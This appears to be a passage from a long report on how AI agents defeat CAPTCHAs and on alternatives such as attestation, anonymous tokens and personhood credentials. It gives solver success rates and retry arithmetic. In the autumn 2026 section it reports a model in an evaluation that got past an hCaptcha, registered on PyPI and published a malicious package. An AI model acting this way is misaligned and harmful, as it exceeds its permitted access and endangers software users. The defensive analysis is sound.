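A limit on accounts can't stop an agent that needs only one. To keep that agent out, a site would have to check whether a person is present. Sites usually do this with a CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), which they put in front of actions that attract abuse, such as opening an account or submitting a form. More than 10 million commercial websites have one, according to *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025).

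### Security from unsolved problems

Von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford set out the theory in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003). A program generates and marks the test, so a site can check millions of visitors without employing anyone to do it. The test uses a task that people find easy but nobody yet knows how to automate. Designers can publish how the test works, because its security depends on the task being hard to automate and not on a secret. Many cryptographic codes similarly rely on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. Von Ahn and colleagues saw a benefit even if a test was broken, because anyone who wrote a program that passed it would have solved an open problem in AI.

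A CAPTCHA depends on people having a skill that agents lack, so it protects a site only until researchers solve the task behind it. AI companies are now trying to build models that can read, recognise objects, follow instructions and use a browser.

### From distorted letters to behavioural scores

*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a short history showing that each kind of CAPTCHA relied on a weakness in the software of its time. The earliest tests displayed distorted letters that ordinary text-reading software could not read. Mori and Malik published a program that broke one such test in 2003, the year of von Ahn's paper, and neural networks later read distorted text more accurately than people. Sites then turned to grids of photographs, where the visitor selects every square that contains, say, a traffic light. The designers assumed that programs could not recognise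 objects in varied scenes, but better image recognition later made this possible. In 2024 Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer published *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, about Google's version.

Companies such as Arkose Labs next used logic puzzles, in which visitors had to rotate an object or match icons according to a rule. A program that can only label pictures can't solve these. Multimodal language models, which take in pictures and text together, can read and apply the rule, and by late 2025 they were solving many of these puzzles.

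Sites also score visitors' behaviour, including how they move a pointer or touch a screen, often without showing them a puzzle. hCaptcha (2026), which sells these tests, writes that most people who pass through its paid services notice nothing. Behavioural scoring is still widely used, but it has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which programs learned to imitate human patterns of interaction. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* adds that developers built these systems to stop simple scripts, which behave very differently from people, whereas AI agents operate real browsers.

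Customers can get past CAPTCHAs without better software by using commercial services that pay people to solve them. Wang and colleagues put these services' accuracy at roughly 80 to 90 per cent, their speed at a few seconds to tens of seconds, and their price at 0.5 to 2 US cents per puzzle. Some services now combine human workers with AI. No puzzle can exclude the workers, because they are human, as the test requires. But the test is meant to check the visitor who will use the account, and that visitor may be a different person or a program.

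A price of 2 cents adds little to what sellers already charge for getting an account through a phone check.

### Which puzzles models could solve

Wang and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on 378 puzzles of 18 types. Each model received the picture and the site's own instruction and had one attempt. The models solved 42.3 per cent on average, and the best, GPT-5, solved 59.4 per cent.

The models' success rates varied widely between types of CAPTCHA. On eleven types, such as selecting an animal or finding a path, the models averaged more than 40 per cent, and Wang and colleagues class these as broken. On six others, including adding up dice and clicking icons in a set order, the average was below 20 per cent. GPT-5 often described the right place in words but gave coordinates that missed it, once by more than 700 pixels. Wang and colleagues used this weakness to redesign the animal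 puzzle so that it required counting and a precise position. The best models' success rate then fell from over 95 per cent to zero.

Precision soon stopped being a dependable obstacle. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models operate simulated web pages in *HLL*, a test published that June. Each model saw the screen, clicked or dragged, saw the result and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or moves. Claude Opus 4.6 clicked pictures in the right order in 96.5 per cent of cases and aligned a slider in 98 per cent, but it succeeded in only 56 per cent of cases with similar icons. The puzzles differ from those that Wang and colleagues used, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the best model could clearly solve many puzzles of this kind.

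HLL covers ten families of puzzle under varied conditions. One version surrounds the puzzle with irrelevant or misleading page content, and another makes the puzzle harder. A third accepts a correct answer only if the record of clicks, drags and page changes matches how a visitor is supposed to solve the puzzle. The four strongest models scored as follows, in per cent.

| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Process checked |
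|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |
| Grok-4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 11.3 |

Clutter lowered three of the four scores and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged. Checking the process had a much larger effect. On the eight of ten families that this version covers, Claude Opus 4.6's average fell from 88.0 per cent without the check to 23.8 per cent with it. That put it behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored lower than Claude under every other condition. At the time, these models were better at producing the right answer than at producing it in the expected way.

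These results don't yet show that sites should check the process instead. Song and colleagues wrote their own rules for a proper solution and did not try to reproduce the full detection systems of commercial services. The scores also cover only AI models. A person who has a tremor or uses a keyboard instead of a mouse might also leave an unusual record, and the results don't show how many such people the checks would turn away.

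Liu and colleagues tried to design new puzzles that would again be easier for people than for programs. They first confirmed that current models could solve the older ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro selected the right animal every time, and leading models solved 80 to 90 per cent of Bingo puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two squares of a grid to complete a line. These puzzles break down into short steps that an agent can check one at a time.

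The 27 new families avoid such steps. In some, a shape becomes visible only through movement. Others require the visitor to count holes, judge a reflection or track an object that disappears from view. The main test set contains 519 puzzles. In a small study, people solved 98.8 per cent and took 31 seconds on average. The best agent, running GPT-5.2, solved 5.9 per cent, and the other five models solved between 0.9 and 3.2 per cent. Extra reasoning helped very little, raising Gemini 3 Flash from 0.6 per cent at its lowest setting to 3.2 per cent at its highest.

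Part of this gap comes from how Liu and colleagues chose the puzzles. They tested each candidate family on Gemini 3 Flash and kept it only if the model solved fewer than 30 per cent of a pilot set and people solved more than 90 per cent. This can't explain the whole gap, because the other models weren't used to select puzzles and also did badly. GPT-5.2 was probably tested on few puzzles, though. Its score in every family is a multiple of 20 per cent, which suggests five puzzles per family and about eight correct answers in total.

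These scores don't show the limit of what AI can do now. The newest models in HLL date from early 2026 and those in Next-Gen CAPTCHAs from late 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have produced stronger models since. A solver can also improve without a new model. Schneier (2026), in *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs*, quotes research on a system that learns from the puzzles it attempts and reached 85.4 per cent across 16 types. The researchers simulated a year in which the CAPTCHA's operator altered its images every month to defeat the system, and the system recovered every time.

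Liu and colleagues can replace their puzzles quickly because software generates both the puzzles and the answers for 25 of the 27 families. But new puzzles from the same family protect mainly against memorised answers. Once models learn the underlying skill, designers have to find a new family that people still solve much better than models do.

### Repeated attempts

A site that allows only one attempt would turn away many people who misread a picture or slipped with the mouse. Most sites therefore allow several, and this helps programs too. Let p be the probability that a solver passes a single puzzle. If its attempts are independent, it fails k of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that it passes at least once is

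1 − (1 − p)^k.

Three of the success rates above show what a few more attempts can do.

| Success rate on one puzzle | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (GPT-5.2 on the new families) | 17% | 46% |
| 23.8% (Claude Opus 4.6 with the process checked) | 56% | 93% |
| 40% (the line above which Wang and colleagues class a type as broken) | 78% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues consider even a 50 per cent pass rate for machines a critical failure and want it close to zero, because a single success can be enough to get in. A rate of 5.9 per cent meets that standard only if the site also limits attempts. If the site counts attempts by account or session, the agent's operator may be able to get more by starting a new one. The limit is then only as strong as the site's defence against extra identities.

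The formula can also exaggerate the danger. Wang and colleagues apply it to one model on one type of puzzle, where a constant p is a fair assumption. It is less reliable when p is an average over many types. Suppose a solver passes every puzzle in half the families and none in the other half, for an average of 50 per cent. If the site picks a new family at random each time, the solver has an 87.5 per cent chance of passing within three attempts, as the formula predicts. If the site keeps using the first family it picked, the chance stays at 50 per cent however often the solver tries. GPT-5.2 scored zero in 20 of the 27 new families, so further attempts might not have helped it in most of them, although five puzzles per family are too few to be sure.

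The same distinction matters for people. If each attempt had an independent 1.2 per cent chance of failure, only about one person in 7,000 would fail twice in a row. But someone who cannot see the picture will fail every time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may burden people with disabilities disproportionately and suggest that sites offer alternatives. Programs can attempt those alternatives too.

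Even when a model can solve a puzzle, the cost might deter an attacker. GPT-5.2's run cost $3,122, or more than $100 for each puzzle it solved, and some models took between 16 and 77 minutes on a single hard puzzle. Liu and colleagues conclude that automated attacks on the new puzzles would be ruinously expensive. However, an attacker could instead hire a human solving service, which charges a few cents per CAPTCHA. People solve the new puzzles in about half a minute, so there is little reason to expect hired workers to charge much more for them.

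hCaptcha defends its puzzles on different grounds. It claims that they raise attackers' costs and slow them down, and so reduce the number of attacks. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for large campaigns. At 2 cents each, 10,000 puzzles cost $200, and the delay adds to that. For an operator who wants one account for one agent, the cost is 2 cents, or half a minute of the operator's own time. After that the agent can use the account for as long as the project lets it.

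### Contradictory reports in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a configuration error in a cybersecurity evaluation had given the model Claude Mythos 5 access to the open internet, although its instructions said it had none. The model tried to open an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, to upload a malicious package.

Registration involved a CAPTCHA, which stumped the model, as Capelouto (2026), in *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*, reported from a transcript 1,022 pages long. Hundreds of those pages concerned the CAPTCHA, an hCaptcha test, according to Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*. At one point the model had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. It went over the same images again and again until the puzzle expired, in an account that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Are AIs Still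 Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*

The model put a great deal of effort into the CAPTCHA and eventually registered the account, though news coverage focused on the comedy of its attempts. Anthropic records that it then published three versions of the package and that 15 systems installed it. An agent that can keep retrying can get through even with a low success rate, at least where the site sets no firm limit on attempts.

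Schneier mentioned this alongside unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", a browser game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. "It's hard to know what to believe right now," he wrote. One of his readers, who had worked in biology for years, could not get past level four, where players have to select pictures of vegetables. The game is a parody that no website uses for protection, but if the reports are right, the model passed tests that some people fail.

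A test from October 2026 had similar results, with AI agents passing most of the checks by hCaptcha and by Turnstile, a Cloudflare check that usually works without a puzzle. The test came from a vendor that ranked its own product against theirs and stood to gain if they did badly. The same caution applies to Roundtable's comparison of five detection systems, including Turnstile, hCaptcha and its own Proof of Human, which finds significant differences in how well they detect agents. Such results may be correct, but a project should not choose a product based on them until someone without a product to sell has repeated the work.

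The September and October reports can both be true. One describes a single model in a single long run, and the other gives a success rate over many checks. An hCaptcha check may consist of a background score or a picture puzzle, and an agent that does well on one may do badly on the other. More capable models are not always more consistent at puzzles. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research in which a model overruled a correct answer from a simple script and lost 20 points, while weaker models accepted what the script gave them. A maintainer can't infer from one failure that agents in general will fail, or from one high score that the tests are useless against all agents.

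### Approved devices and anonymous tokens

Device attestation is one of the proposed replacements for puzzles that don't test the visitor's abilities. A phone or laptop contains a secret key that its owner cannot easily extract, and uses it to sign a statement that the device is genuine and runs approved software. The site, or a service acting for it, then checks the signature. This avoids the race with AI, because a more intelligent model is no better at forging a signature. But a valid signature shows only that an approved machine is present, and an ordinary laptop is just as genuine when its operator runs an agent on it as when the operator types.

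An anonymous token carries the result of one check to other sites. In existing schemes, the visitor's browser creates a random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer. If the visitor passes the issuer's check, the issuer signs the disguised number. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. Another site can verify the signature, but it cannot learn who the visitor is, even with the issuer's help. Each token works once, so the issuer can limit how often a visitor gets through by limiting the visitor's supply of tokens.

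Cloudflare is developing a system called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) with Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and the shopping platform Shopify. Sites with strong knowledge of "personhood" would issue tokens that a browser could present elsewhere. According to TechSpot, a token would show that a human is involved or that an automated agent is acting for one. The system was not yet live at the end of July 2026, according to Manic's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* (2026). Manic writes that websites have never had to separate "is this a person" from "is this agent allowed", but will have to under PACT.

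CBINEWS's *Cloudflare联手主流浏览器，帮网站区分欢迎与不受欢迎的访客* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, notes that nobody has yet defined what counts as strong knowledge of personhood, and that the term seems to include software that a real person has authorised. It compares a token to a CAPTCHA result that sites can share, except that the test would check whether the traffic is welcome, not whether the visitor is human.

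That suits a shop, which may accept an agent that buys shoes for its owner, but not Matplotlib, whose maintainers bar outside agents. MJ Rathbun was acting for its operator, so it might have qualified for a token without deception, depending on how the developers define authorisation.

A limit on tokens helps against large-scale automation. If an issuer allowed each approved device ten tokens a day, an operator with five laptops could get 50, and would have to buy more machines to get more. This is the kind of resource test Douceur analysed, with devices in place of computing power, and it also favours wealthy operators. CBINEWS warns that the criteria could make tokens harder to get for people with certain browsers or network connections. Earlier discussions among Google and Mozilla developers, however, suggest that they don't intend to exclude particular hardware or platforms. A strict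 list of approved systems could reject many open-source contributors, because they build or modify the software on their own machines.

A token is only as informative as the check the issuer made before signing it. If the issuer asks for a solved puzzle, the token has all the puzzle's weaknesses, including that people can be hired to solve it. The issuer could instead verify that each recipient is a real person who has not already received a credential, which requires evidence from outside the browser.

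## How proof of personhood works

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account in the same system. The term comes from work on digital money, and researchers later applied it to AI agents. The issuer needs evidence from outside the browser, which can come from the person's body, a document or acquaintances.

### From a gathering to a credential

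Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin give more influence to members with more computing power or more coins. *Proof-of-Personhood* (Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) proposes giving every member the same chance of creating new coins, which requires a way to count people. It uses a "pseudonym party", an idea that Bryan Ford, a member of the group at the Swiss university EPFL, had proposed with a colleague in 2008.

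The organisers of a party announce a place, a date and a time when the doors will close. Each attendee brings a public key, a long number that anyone may see, and keeps the matching private key secret. After the doors close, nobody else may enter, though people may leave. The attendees file past the organisers, who record each public key and mark its owner with an ink stamp. They then move to a second room and cannot come back. Observers film the event, but attendees may cover their faces because the organisers only need to count bodies. The organisers then publish the list of keys.

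An attendee who later opens an account on a website signs a message with the private key. The signature shows that the signer is on the list but not which entry is theirs. It also produces a tag that is always the same for that person on that site, so the site can refuse a second account. Borge and colleagues named wiki editing as one possible use. Their method comes close to meeting Douceur's conditions, since everyone has one body and the organisers test them all at once.

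Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, separated the idea from both cryptocurrency and gatherings. A personhood credential, in their definition, certifies that its issuer believes the holder to be a real person who has not received one from that issuer before. Any trusted institution could be an issuer, and the system has to meet two requirements:

1. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential. It checks for duplicates at enrolment, and it makes credentials expire or checks their holders again, to limit theft and transfer.
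2. Nobody can link a holder's activities. Each site sees a different pseudonym and learns only that its owner has a valid credential, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

In 2024, AI systems could not pass as a person face to face or forge modern cryptographic signatures, and the proposal relies on both limits. The first is physical, but the second depends on mathematical problems that nobody knew how to solve quickly, so designers have to keep checking that it holds as AI systems get better at mathematics.

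### The life of a credential

Suppose a project allows three open pull requests per credential. Ana, a newcomer, wants to contribute, and she chooses an issuer that accepts passports.

Ana enrols by letting the issuer read the chip in her passport. The issuer checks the passport number against its list of numbers already used and turns her away if it finds a match. Otherwise it adds the number to the list. Her phone creates a private key and a public key, and the issuer adds the public key to a published list of, say, 50,000 valid ones. The issuer does not record which passport led to which key, and it must not store anything else that could connect the two lists, such as the time of each entry.

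When Ana visits the project, she must prove she holds the private key for one of the 50,000 entries. An ordinary signature would reveal which entry, and every site she used could then recognise her. So she uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything more. In a simple version, the project sends her a series of random challenges. Someone who holds the private key for an entry can answer all of them. Anyone else has an even chance of failing each one, so their chance of passing 20 is less than one in a million. Practical systems compress the exchange into one short message.

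The project also needs to recognise Ana if she returns. Her phone computes a pseudonym

N = F(k, s),

where k is her private key, s is the project's name and F is a function that nobody can run backwards. The same key and project always give the same N, which cryptographers call a nullifier. Her zero-knowledge proof covers this step too, so she cannot simply invent a pseudonym.

The project stores N with a count of Ana's open pull requests. Once she has three open, it refuses a fourth until a maintainer merges or closes one. If Ana opens a second GitHub account, her phone produces the same N, so the count is still three. If the project bans N, a new account will not get her back in. She has a different pseudonym at another project, so the two projects would find no match if they compared their records, and neither has learned her name.

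An operator with 50 accounts but one credential could therefore have only three open pull requests instead of 150, whether a person or an agent wrote them.

Losing a phone causes more trouble, because an issuer that kept no link between passports and keys does not know which key to cancel. If it replaces credentials on request, some people will falsely claim a loss to get a second one. If it keeps a link, it knows more about its holders than the design intended. Adler and colleagues suggest short expiry periods as a compromise, so that a lost credential soon stops working even if the issuer cannot cancel it.

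A different design computes the tag from a lasting identification number instead of a key on a phone. *Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which several servers jointly transform the number without seeing it, and a public registry rejects any result it already holds. Constructing the proof took about 65 seconds on one thread of a desktop computer, which is tolerable for a single enrolment. The issuer can trace a result to a person by testing the identification numbers it has given out, though outsiders cannot. The prototype therefore does not fully meet the second of Adler and colleagues' requirements, although it does limit each person to one registration.

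*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) aims to give such systems a rigorous foundation. It defines a protocol as secure if nobody can learn or do more with it than they could with an ideal system, which does exactly what it should and reveals nothing else. The definitions cover resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood and preventing anyone from linking a person's activity in different settings. The paper also presents efficient protocols that meet these definitions.

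The framework combines two kinds of credential. A trusted authority issues the first, which certifies that the holder is unique and may include attributes such as age. Acquaintances issue the second to one another to record reputation and real-world dealings. The framework defines precisely what the cryptography can guarantee, but these guarantees depend on the authority being right about who is unique, because no proof can correct the error if it enrolls the same person twice.

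### Four ways to check for duplicates

An issuer can look for duplicates in several ways. Each requires trust in someone, and each has its own way of failing.

| Method | Who has to be honest | Main way it fails | Enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| State documents | The state, and the issuer that reads its documents | Some people have several documents and others have none | No overall count |
| Iris scans (World) | The maker of the scanners and the operator of the register | A compromised scanner could enrol people who do not exist | About 18 million, November 2026 |
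| Simultaneous gatherings | At least one organiser and one server | All the organisers collude, or people attend two events | No current count |
| Simultaneous puzzles (Idena) | Enough of the other members | Programs learn the puzzles, or one party controls many members | Several thousand, April 2022 |

State documents need the least new infrastructure. Modern passports follow a worldwide standard and carry signed data on a chip, so a private issuer can check them without the government's help. Many American identity cards have no such chip, so an issuer that checks them online has to rely on a photograph or video, which AI can fake. British Columbia already issues a similar credential. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a proposal for websites to check that a person is behind each visitor, still describes personhood credentials in general as a concept "without a deployment".

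World, formerly Worldcoin, was the largest of the proof-of-personhood systems that Adler and colleagues listed in 2024. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded it. Its spherical scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are a unique human, according to Torpey's *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (2026). The company reported 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and, according to *Clear Human Web*, now counts about 18 million verified people, or roughly one person in 450 worldwide. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

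Searching for duplicates gets harder as a register grows, because the system has to compare each newcomer with everyone already in it. Suppose, to use an invented error rate, that it mistook two different people for each other once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, it would wrongly reject about 1.8 per cent of newcomers as duplicates. With a billion enrolled, it would reject most of them. Any biometric system meant for the whole world has the same problem and needs either extraordinary accuracy or a good appeals process.

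Gatherings avoid both documents and biometrics. Organisers could serve more than one town by holding them in many places at the same time, so that nobody could attend two. But everyone who wants a credential has to turn up at a fixed time, and again when it expires. Borge and colleagues imagined a local gathering every few months. C4DT's *Proof-of-Personhood*, a page from an EPFL research centre, lists support for the group's software as inactive.

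Idena verifies its members online rather than in person. They all solve puzzles at the same time, so that one person cannot easily complete two sets. People create the puzzles by hand, because Idena's developers expected AI to learn any kind that software could generate. Recent models' success with CAPTCHAs makes it doubtful that handmade puzzles are safe either. In 2020, according to *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Idena had more than 4,000 members, each earning the equivalent of $50 to $60 a month in cryptocurrency. The payments were meant to make membership worth keeping, but *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024) describes how "puppeteers" took control of many members' keys. The system reached a crisis in May 2022.

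### The case for credentials

Adler and colleagues find the alternatives to proof of personhood inadequate, including CAPTCHAs, fees and phone checks. Software that detects AI-written text makes mistakes, and it can't catch an account that only votes, clicks or reposts what people wrote. A selfie with an identity card gives a site far more information than it needs, and AI can fake one. Proof of personhood can rely instead on a passport or a person's eyes, which a model does not gain by becoming more capable.

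Proof of personhood appeals to open projects mainly because limits and bans would apply to people instead of accounts. If each person had only one name per project, newcomers would no longer have to "pay their dues", as they do in Friedman and Resnick's model, and maintainers could treat beginners well from the start. Ford (2021), in the talk *Proof of Personhood*, suggested that sites like Wikipedia could again become "editable 'by default'" without abuse from people with several accounts.

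Ford also argues that an online community that cannot count its members cannot hold a fair vote, so companies end up governing it. In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), he argues that votes should depend on personhood rather than identity, because people can lose or sell documents but remain people until they die. That is a good reason to give everyone a vote, but a person can lose a personhood credential just as easily as a passport.

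Credentials might also help people mistaken for machines. Adler and colleagues imagine Bob, who can no longer speak fluently and uses an AI version of his voice on the phone. Companies that filter out AI callers keep hanging up on him. A contributor who relies on AI tools because of an injury could face similar suspicion. A credential would be evidence that a person is behind the account, though it would not show who wrote the code.

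Finally, supporters see credentials as a way to protect privacy. Without an anonymous way to limit abuse, sites may start demanding legal names, and governments may build systems that connect those names to everything people do online. A credential that shows only that its holder is one person reveals much less.

### Objections and replies

Many privacy groups object to biometric enrolment, regardless of how the data is handled afterwards. People can replace a stolen password but not their irises, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a scanner secretly keeps copies. Several governments have restricted World's data collection, though some later lifted the restrictions. Supporters reply that issuers can use documents instead, encrypt what they store and publish the designs of their devices. World has published the Orb's design, but Adler and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully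 prove that the hardware is trustworthy.

Checks after enrolment raise the same concern. According to *BioBind* (2026), World has one check that compares faces on the user's phone. It also has a draft design that would send the raw images to a sealed-off part of a cloud computer and use the signed result in a zero-knowledge proof. The site would receive no information about the user's face, but the user would have to trust the cloud system. Unlinkable pseudonyms also offer little protection to someone who uses the same public GitHub account for every project, because anyone can already track that account's activity.

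The objection that proof of personhood excludes people is harder to answer. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep one. An Orb may be hundreds of kilometres away, and in-person gatherings exclude people who cannot travel or take time off. Supporters point out that nearly everyone has some usable biometric feature, and that several issuers using different methods could reach people a single issuer would miss. They also expect people who run sites without credentials to become suspicious of all strangers, which would exclude people too.

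Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials optional and using them to unlock extra services instead of basic ones. That would protect people without a credential, but it would do much less to keep agents out of a project, because if strangers can send pull requests without credentials, so can agents. The project could put those requests in a separate queue with a fixed limit, but agents might fill the queue and crowd out the people it was meant to serve.

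Issuers would also gain considerable power. An issuer could refuse a credential to someone it disliked, or create false ones for its own use. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Private issuers have their own interests, and World's are tied to a cryptocurrency called WLD. Torpey found that some of the first financial firms set to try World's check for video calls had also bought WLD, either themselves or through their cryptocurrency arms. Adler worked at OpenAI, which Altman runs. The paper discloses Altman's connection to World and says it endorses no particular system.

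The usual remedy is to have many issuers, so that people can avoid one they distrust, but this weakens the limit on each person. If Ana's project accepted three issuers and she enrolled with all of them, she could have nine open pull requests instead of three. That is still far below 150, and Adler and colleagues think a small, bounded number of credentials per person is worth the gain in freedom. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone has already used it with another issuer. But any added issuer might be careless or corrupt, and just one that created thousands of false credentials would defeat the project's limit.

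The last objection concerns anonymity. Even if a credential reveals no name, people may not trust that and stop saying risky things. Others may ignore contributors who have no credential. Ford notes that separate personas for work, home and hobbies are normal, and questions whether people should have to prove that they have no other persona. A strict limit of one account per person would prevent someone from keeping two unconnected accounts on a site, even for good reasons. The reply is that each site can choose its own limit and allow, for example, three verified accounts per person without linking them.

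Lasting bans also affect people whom a project mistakes for agents. When names are free, they can open another account and try again, but a credential would prevent that. At the error rates in the earlier examples, where most of those flagged were people, a project that banned everyone it flagged would permanently exclude more people than agents. Adler and colleagues recognise the danger for people who break a rule by accident and ask sites to make their rules clear in advance. Someone whom a detector has wrongly flagged needs a proper appeal, which takes more of the maintainers' time.

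### Use in open commons

No major open-source project, wiki or journal appears to require a personhood credential from its contributors as of late 2026. World's best-known partners are commercial services. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, names Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. Gitcoin, which raises money for open-source projects, planned in 2020 to adopt Idena and another proof-of-personhood system to count supporters fairly, not to screen code.

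The Linux kernel project, which develops the core of the Linux operating system, has the most advanced plans for proof of personhood. They began in response to the attack on XZ, a widely used Linux utility. An attacker using a fake identity, probably working for a state, spent two years becoming an XZ maintainer and nearly caused a catastrophe. In October 2024 the Linux Foundation's chief executive, Jim Zemlin, asked for a way to let developers prove they were real people without a central identity database, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*.

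The Linux kernel's present system relies on developers vouching for people they know. An applicant for a kernel.org account needs a cryptographic key signed by at least two existing account holders, who thereby confirm that they have worked with the applicant and know who the applicant is. The signatures are not meant to verify official papers, according to *Getting a kernel.org account*. These accounts are for trusted developers, so the rule does not screen every stranger who sends a patch.

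A February 2026 conference session described work on replacing this system with "First Person" credentials in a digital wallet, starting with the kernel (LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026*). In October, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) presented the idea to Linux developers in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*. Montgomery is also one of Choudhuri's co-authors. The programme for another 2026 conference where Reed spoke (Reed, 2026) still called the use of such proofs "our proposal".

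A credential showing only that the XZ developer was one real person would probably not have prevented the attack. The developer used a false name, but a human employee of a state agency could have enrolled like anyone else, and the credential would have hidden the employee's real name. The kernel proposal therefore also relies on credentials from people who know a developer.

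## Lent, sold and delegated personhood credentials

An issuer of personhood credentials can check who enrols, but it cannot see who uses a credential afterwards. A project that treats credentials as evidence of human work therefore trusts holders not to lend, sell or delegate them.

### From a credential to a contribution

When a pull request arrives with a valid proof from Ana's phone, a maintainer might reason like this:

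1. Someone used a valid credential to send this pull request.
2. The issuer gave that credential to a real person who has no other.
3. Therefore a real person made this pull request.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the holder has not let anyone or anything else use the credential. Cryptography supports step 1 and the enrolment check supports step 2, but neither supports that assumption. The proof shows only that some device had access to Ana's private key. It would look the same whether Ana had written the code herself, sold the key to a stranger or connected it to an agent on her laptop.

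Even if an iris scanner made no mistakes at enrolment, the project would still not know whether people later lent, sold or delegated their credentials.

Selling a credential does more damage than connecting an agent to it. A buyer who already has a credential now has two, and can have six open pull requests instead of the three allowed per person. If Ana connects her own agent, she is still limited to three.

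### Rented accounts on Idena

The most detailed field evidence comes from Idena, the network whose members all solve handmade puzzles at the same time. In *Compressed to 0: The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (2024), Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman track Idena's accounts from the network's launch in August 2019 to its crisis in May 2022.

Idena was good at keeping bots out. Every one to three weeks, members had two minutes to solve six puzzles, and the study reports that no bot managed to create an account during those years. A few unusually quick people may have kept two accounts, or very rarely three.

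Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked a fifth of each account's earnings as a deposit. Anyone with the account's key could withdraw the deposit by closing the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could do this after the sale, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

Instead, operators held the keys, collected the earnings and paid people to keep solving the puzzles, an arrangement closer to renting.

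Ohlhaver and colleagues worked this out from Idena's public transaction records, community chats and private messages that operators had sent to the Idena team. At first they had little more than anecdotes, because the accounts looked independent. The groups became visible after March 2021, when Idena began to let accounts join open pools, in which one operator ran the software for everyone and did not need the members' keys. The researchers examined by hand all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that the operators had the keys anyway, such as many accounts acting at the same moment or members' earnings flowing to the operator. All 31 showed evidence of shared keys. Transfers of money between pools suggested that they had 23 separate controllers.

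By May 2022, those 23 controllers held at least 40 per cent of the network's accounts and distributed about 48 per cent of its rewards, though they made up less than 0.6 per cent of the separate parties on it. Three of the controllers held about 19 per cent of the accounts. The share of accounts outside any pool had fallen from 62 to 27 per cent in less than a year.

An account earned roughly $2 to $14 a round for at most half an hour's work. Nobody knows exactly what the participants received. Two operators, in Russia and Indonesia, who together controlled about 14 per cent of all accounts, confirmed that they paid people. At the median wages in the study, half an hour of work cost $1.09 in Russia and $0.36 in Indonesia, so even a $2 round could leave a profit. An operator in Egypt shared images of children taking part. The researchers could not establish whether anyone had paid the children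 or if the children thought it was a game.

Sharing a key does not prove exploitation, since a member may be happy to let someone else handle the technical work. Ohlhaver and colleagues argue that most members did not understand what they had given up, because nobody seemed to advertise a key-keeping service or complain about a bad one, as would be expected if thousands of people had knowingly bought it. This argument from silence is weaker than the evidence about the keys. But a project trying to identify who is behind an account doesn't need to know whether members understood the arrangement, because in either case the person who passed the test did not control the account.

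The 40 per cent figure may be too low. The researchers did not examine 84 smaller pools, which held another 21.5 per cent of accounts. They also had little financial reason to exaggerate the failure, because Nikulin founded Idena and both he and Berman hold its tokens.

The study concludes that Idena filtered out bots but not "humans acting like programmable bots", a problem it considers inseparable from collusion in general. It also treats the trade in accounts as an early stage. Once a system makes sales difficult, people with money start to buy other people's time instead. Idena added warnings to its puzzle screens to tell participants what was going on, but the pools kept growing.

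Unlike Idena, open projects don't pay people for having an account. Idena's rewards covered the cost of renting, whereas an operator who rents a credential to send pull requests needs some other reason to spend the money. Still, Idena checked its members every few weeks, and a passport-based issuer seems unlikely to require checks that often.

### Sales of World credentials

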